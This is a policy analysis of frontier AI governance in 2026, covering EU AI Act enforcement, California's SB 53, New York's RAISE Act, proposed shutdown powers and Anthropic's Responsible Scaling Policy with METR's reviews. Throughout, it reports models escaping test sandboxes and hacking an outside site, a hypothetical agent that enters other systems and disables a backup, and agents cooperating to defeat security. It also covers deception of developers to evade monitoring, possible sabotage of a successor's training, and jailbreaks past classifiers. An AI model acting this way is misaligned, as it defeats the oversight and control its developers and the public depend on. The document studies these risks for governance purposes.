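Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, either through "alternative adequate means" or by following a European standard once one exists. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, so Meta's decision not to sign could mean more work for the company if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

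### The Commission's powers, and their use so far

The Commission's formal powers over these companies began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) note, but most of today's leading models are newer than that. The main powers are in four articles:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information.
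- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or use independent experts, and the Commission can request access to the source code.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a company's own promises binding.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

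A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe as much as €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing a "request" under these articles can lead to a fine. In The Next Web, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out that a misleading answer or a blocked evaluation is an offence in itself.

Under the earlier, informal arrangement, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. Since August, the Commission has been able to set a deadline for such access, which could make a considerable difference.

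The European Commission still prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a large number of copyright questions alongside those on safety and cybersecurity. Many of the recipients therefore probably don't make models with systemic risk.

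The questions about the most advanced models concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing. By 6 December the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic but had "only sent requests for information", according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had announced no fine or market restriction under these rules.

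Limited staff and political pressure from the US may slow enforcement. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, but they have to check the work of companies with far larger research teams. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

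### Can the AI Office reject a company's limits?

Critics say the Code lets companies set their own limits, and its text largely supports that criticism. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, decides what risk is acceptable and chooses the size of its safety margin. A signatory may also describe a risk as "moderate" without giving a probability. Two developers could get identical results from identical models, make opposite decisions, and both write justifications that look compliant.

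Defenders reply, with some justification, that regulators can reject an inadequate framework. A company must justify its limits, and its framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. Signing the Code also gives a company no immunity, because following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company can release a model without the AI Office approving its framework, so there is no step at which the Office would reject it. Suppose Heron's developer had set tier 2 at 95% of the laboratory steps instead of half, so that Heron went on sale without the extra safeguards. The AI Office could ask the company to explain the number and, if the answer were poor, test Heron. If the tests raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could request safeguards or a recall. It could also fine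 the company for breaching Article 55, after giving it a hearing. Customers could be using Heron during much of this process.

Article 93's general power to make a company comply refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not to Article 55. The Commission might therefore be unable to order a company to fix a weak safety framework until an evaluation had shown that the model itself was a serious concern. It could still fine the company without such an order, but the fine would not itself add safeguards to the model.

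The AI Office could most easily challenge a developer whose risk limit is much looser than its peers'. If most developers add safeguards when novices complete half the steps, one that waits for 95% will struggle to argue that its limit is state of the art. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with leading companies' commitments and practices. The AI Office could make similar comparisons between frameworks, using unredacted copies. If all the companies loosened their limits together, the AI Office would need its own view of acceptable risk, which the Code doesn't supply.

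For now, the critics are closer to the truth about how the limits are set, but the defenders are right that a company can be punished for setting a bad one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months will determine whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. The private dialogues may already have led some companies to tighten their limits, but outsiders can't tell. A public decision explaining why one company's limit was too high would give every other developer something to compare its own limit with.

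## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and proposals for shutdown powers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their frontier safety frameworks, and the state can fine a developer that violates its own framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets officials block a model or shut it down. So far that power exists only in proposals, several of which appeared in autumn 2026 after models broke out of their developers' test environments.

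In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a means of shutdown, submit to outside audits and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a disaster before acting, according to a California State Assembly analysis. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced the narrower SB 53. To placate opponents, legislators later removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to another Assembly analysis.

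*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for the approach that remains. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and leaves public bodies to check it. The trust component is well developed, but without the audits, verification depends mostly on what companies choose to write down.

### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

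Three definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* determine who has to do what:

- A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run.
- A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
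- A **large frontier developer** also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report incidents. Large developers have several further duties, and they are the only ones the state can fine under the Act. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would therefore have to report an accident but would face no penalty under the Act if it didn't.

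### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

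These numbers measure harm rather than model capability, so each company still has to decide how capable a model must be before it poses a material risk of a disaster that size.

A critical safety incident, the event that triggers a report, can take four forms:

1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
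3. People lose control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

Only the fourth can serve as an early warning, because the other three require that someone has already been harmed. Heron, the hypothetical agent that entered a neighbouring system and switched off a backup, hurt nobody. Unless Heron had also deceived its developer, the company would not have to report the incident to California, although the EU's Code would probably require a report within five days.

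### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and who is in charge. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this report can be part of a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that many developers already issue with a model.

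SB 53 also requires large developers to send California a summary about every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including unreleased ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. China's filing system has no equivalent requirement. However, the summaries are confidential, and if a company underestimates a danger, its summary will understate the risk to the state.

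Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and the public can submit reports too. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a developer's report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use of a model was involved. It doesn't have to include a cause or a remedy, so an official who wanted to warn other developers would have to go back to the company for that information.

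The office can share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act calls for anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't count the reports or judge how the office separates urgent reports from the rest. Singer and colleagues list that sorting among the choices that will shape the law's effect.

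Whistleblower protection partly makes up for the secrecy. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible manager, and the company may not retaliate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Other employees, such as data-centre technicians, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

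The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. A big developer would probably suffer more harm from public embarrassment, or from a customer's lawyers learning that it had broken a commitment.

### The July break-outs fell outside the law

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. State officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), though it looked like the sort of event that a frontier AI law should bring to a regulator's attention. It probably fell outside the law's definitions because nobody died or was injured, the damage was presumably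 far below $1 billion, and the fourth category requires deception of the developer as well as a break-in. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Serious incidents would include conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition is narrow and fits what had just happened to OpenAI, but it improves on the current law because it does not require an injury.

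### What New York does differently

New York's law is mostly a copy. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators negotiated some additions back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Its main differences from SB 53 are these:

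- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.
- There is no separate section protecting whistleblowers.

As in California, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and IRMI notes that private citizens get no right to sue under it.

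New York adopted California's concept of a critical safety incident and its wording, so a break-out that injures nobody will probably go unreported there too. This limits the value of New York's reporting deadline, which is twelve days shorter. The new office's rule-making power may prove more valuable, because the office could specify what a useful report contains. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, sees the Act as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal standard in place of many state laws.

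### Most Claude models of 2026 may fall below the line

Both laws depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which legislators chose when it seemed safe to assume that the best models would exceed it. Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on that assumption on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

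The comparison with SB 53 is fair only if both figures count the same things, which they appear to do. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a social media clarification that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's does. A commenter in the same discussion notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

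If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough. It still has to publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and run an internal reporting channel. But many of the other duties apply only to the individual models above the threshold. A Claude model below it needs no transparency report under SB 53, and if that model escaped and injured someone, the Act would only encourage Anthropic to report it. A company whose models are all below the threshold has no duties under the Act, even if one of them is the most capable in the world.

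A model can fall just short of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule of thumb from the EU section is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If Heron has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 25 trillion tokens, its first stage of training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 7.5 × 10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning adds another 1.5 × 10^25, the total is 9 × 10^25, so California doesn't count Heron as a frontier model, although the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. Six months after Heron goes on sale, the company uses 2 × 10^25 more operations to teach it to use computers. The total passes 10^26, and the same product now falls under SB 53. That is defensible, since the extra training may well have made Heron more dangerous, but SB 53 didn't require anyone to report an accident during Heron's first six months on sale.

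Better methods widen the gap over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then a year later a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with one that takes about 7 × 10^25. Only the first would legally be a frontier model, though both would have the same abilities. A company can also use a very large model to generate training material for a smaller one, and the Act doesn't clearly count that computing toward the smaller model's total.

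Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations is the obvious fix. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed cutoff at that level could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, which looks too high for most of Anthropic's models after Kaplan's disclosure. His worry about small companies is reasonable, but SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue as well as computing, so a lower computing threshold would add few duties for a company with little revenue.

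Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks ability more closely than raw computing does because it also reflects better methods. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their coding, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss would be a poor replacement for a trigger based on computing, though useful as a second one.

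California can't change SB 53's threshold quickly, because any change needs a new law. An early draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the state's technology department. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

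### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom had already started work on a new law. His September order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that had worked together to defeat security measures. It led to a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts and the emergency office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarised the recommendations on 18 November:

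- **Baseline standards.** The state, instead of the companies, would set minimum standards for all AI developers.
- **Independent verification.** Outsiders would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- **Emergency shutdown.** Developers would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also have to report more kinds of incident.
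- **Caps on self-improvement.** The state could limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

California has already enacted some of the law that the second item needs. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The recommendation would make such checks compulsory, restoring in a stronger form the audits that legislators cut from SB 53. Applying standards to all developers would also avoid the compute problem, although a sensible legislature would presumably ask less of companies that make low-risk products, such as recipe apps.

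The recommendations are not yet binding, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). State legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, including AB 1 and the much more aggressive SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomed AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

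### Three proposals in Congress

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53, but members of Congress have made three major proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

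Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which neither California nor the EU requires. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Those evaluators might have seen the July break-outs as they happened. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

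| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop or slow a model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law since 1 January 2026 | None |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026 | None |
| RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | None |
| California's November recommendations | Advice to legislators | Emergency shutdown; caps on self-improvement |
| SB 27 | State bill, introduced on 7 December | Limits on research computing and on internal use of new models |
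| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Approval before release; blocking |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Blocking; limits on the growth of capabilities |

### Who decides that there is an emergency?

The case for emergency powers starts with a company's incentives. Suppose copies of Heron have entered three hospitals' networks, and suspending the service would cost its developer $10 million a day. The engineers think they can fix the fault by the weekend without a suspension. Under SB 53, the state could receive a report, if the event qualified, and might later seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company had broken its own framework. It could not use SB 53 to make the company suspend the service in the meantime. A court might eventually order a suspension, but an agent can do a lot of damage before then.

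A shutdown power would also be useful in years when nobody invokes it, because a company that may receive an order at any hour needs someone to take the call and a procedure that works. Under the recommendations, someone would check that procedure beforehand. A law of this kind would force every developer to name the person who can pause a model, since Carlucci and colleagues could not find out who has that authority.

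Critics object that the triggers are undefined, and the evidence so far supports them. The governor's summary gives no test for an "emergency" or for a "dangerous" model. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a federal proposal's main requirements relied on methods "that do not yet exist", including metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control. If the trigger is vague, an official might switch off a model that hospitals and banks depend on because of an alarming news story, or might fear a lawsuit and wait for proof until the damage is done.

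The objection is much stronger against the caps than against the shutdown power, because legislators can tie a shutdown to observable events. For example, the state could issue an order if a model has entered an outside system without permission and its developer can't show within six hours that every copy involved has stopped. The order could cover only those copies at first, lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and exempt uses where a sudden stop would endanger patients. OpenAI's suggested definition of a serious incident is already close to the first condition, unauthorized entry. A shutdown order would still be useless against a model whose weights are public.

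Self-improvement has no such event. If the test is whether a model designs its successor "without human input", a company can avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each design. If any use of AI in AI research counts, the cap covers every leading laboratory today.

SB 27 avoids this problem by limiting things that an inspector could measure. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, describe two mechanisms that would begin on 1 April 2027. A very large developer could use only a set percentage of its computing for frontier research, and it would have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The bill would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending test would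 cover an efficient developer that SB 53 might miss. An inspector would still have to decide which computing counts as research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label it as something else. But accountants have more practice with that kind of dispute than anyone has with measuring loss of control.

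## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, promising to stop by itself if necessary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The bills that legislators introduced in late 2026 would instead give governments the power to stop a frontier model.

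Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Version 3 of the policy makes narrower promises to delay, which depend on what rivals do, and adds regular public risk reports. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the 2023 version, level 1 covered systems such as chess programs, which pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Level 2 covered the leading chatbots of the time, which could provide some dangerous information but were not much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to operate by itself. Anthropic left the definition of level 4 for later.

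Anthropic tested a model whenever its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold testing interval, a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would be tested again before it could become dangerous. If a model triggered the warning, the company had to put the next safety level's safeguards in place or pause.

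Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates because the science of evaluation couldn't support such a precise figure. A "level" now meant a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model. Anthropic also now had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

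### Level 3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated level 3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. This didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model.

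The deployment half of Level 3 guards against misuse by customers. Classifiers, which are separate programs trained to spot dangerous requests about weapons, read each conversation as it happens and can block an answer. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways round them. The security half protects the model's weights. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would have to copy them slowly with this limit in place, which gives security staff time to notice.

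Anthropic had both halves of the level 3 standard ready on release day, so the release did not show whether it would have held the model back without them. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it had also made the security half easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 has to stop. Anthropic argued that a weapons plot would more probably start with a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than with theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but a standard is a weak constraint if the company can change it the week before it applies.

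### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It justifies the change with a collective-action argument that the overall risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little or even backfire. If one developer paused to install safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

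Whether it is safer for a careful developer to pause depends on how its work affects its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that two careless developers each create a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careful one creates 0.1%. If the careful developer's research cuts each rival's risk to 0.9%, continuing is slightly safer, because the total risk is about 1.9% if all three continue and 2% if the careful one pauses and its research stops. But if competition from the careful developer also makes its rivals hurry, raising their risk back to 1% each, the total is 2.1% and pausing is safer.

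The argument works only if a careful company improves its rivals' practices more than it speeds up their development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it does. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". It is hard to see how anyone could measure which effect is larger.

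*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously accepts the change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. However, it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them.

### What Anthropic promises alone

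Version 3 of the policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Both sets cover four dangers: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. For each danger, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely. The policy no longer lists exact safeguards for future models because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

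For known weapons, Anthropic's plan for itself nearly matches its recommendation. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4. The plan and the recommendation differ widely for automated research. Anthropic recommends that no user, even one backed by a leading state, become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the model or its stolen weights. For its own part, it promises to complete ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for problems, and examine its models' behaviour systematically. These measures are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still have weights that a state could steal.

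Promises to delay a model appear only in an appendix about competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and is clearly ahead | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
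| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Rivals are close behind and at least one is careless | "Strongly consider" pausing | No |

The last situation is the one that motivated the whole change, and probably the one the industry is in.

Both firm promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, for which Anthropic sets a very high threshold. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the pace would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

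Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to settle whether it is crossed when AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year, but AI tools brought it back to its earlier rate of ninefold. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, even though the tools doubled the pace, because the earlier trend might continue without accelerating.

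A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen falls below this bar. Anthropic promises stronger protections for such a model but does not promise to withhold it if those protections prove inadequate. This is hard to reconcile with the company's Seoul promise to stop if it couldn't keep severe risks below its thresholds, which made no exception for careless rivals. California's SB 53 may not help either, since Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance framework.

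### A line that can keep moving

Critics of the collective-action argument reply that a company reasoning this way never has to stop, because each model is only a little more dangerous than the last, some rival is always close behind, and each decision to continue looks sensible by itself. Anthropic's risk ratings illustrate this concern. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. The increase was probably prudent, but no rating requires the company to halt, so Anthropic could keep releasing models as its estimate rose, provided it explained why the benefits justified the releases.

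The old stopping points were less fixed than this criticism suggests. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help would prompt more tests rather than trigger level 3, as the earlier policy required. In 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level. But the critics still have the stronger argument, because Anthropic had to retreat in public and explain itself to abandon the old promise, while the chief executive and one other official can now usually decide to go ahead.

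Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution. It reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). In November it activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The release pause is a commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic decides when it ends.

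### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic has mainly replaced the old promise with disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report on its released models, and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. Staff set out the evidence on each danger, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what to do about the models.

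Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But they have to approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that rivals' models already pose. This safeguard is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument very attractive.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. One goal from February 2026 was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The company completed this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system and compared its results with those from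 bounties run between April and September. A goal like this is easier to check than a promise to keep risk low, but Anthropic itself assessed whether it had been met.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions, or when the Trust requests it. The reviewer then receives an almost complete text, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, which makes it harder to leave out embarrassing information.

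The reports do include embarrassing disclosures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several from August 2026, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either.

### METR's reviews

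METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports even when the policy didn't require it, beginning with a 2025 pilot that led to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers the danger that a model might sabotage the company from within. For example, a model that does much of Anthropic's research could tamper with its successor's training, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether the successor is safe.

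Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this risk was low as of July. Its argument has eight claims, most of which concern one of three things:

- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed.
- **Alignment.** Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
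- **Safeguards.** Monitoring, sandboxes and human review of code would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training contributed much less to their judgement. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

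An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited goes out of date as models improve. By the time of the review, Anthropic was weeks away from releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model than those covered in the report.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process. For its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much better access to non-public data. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

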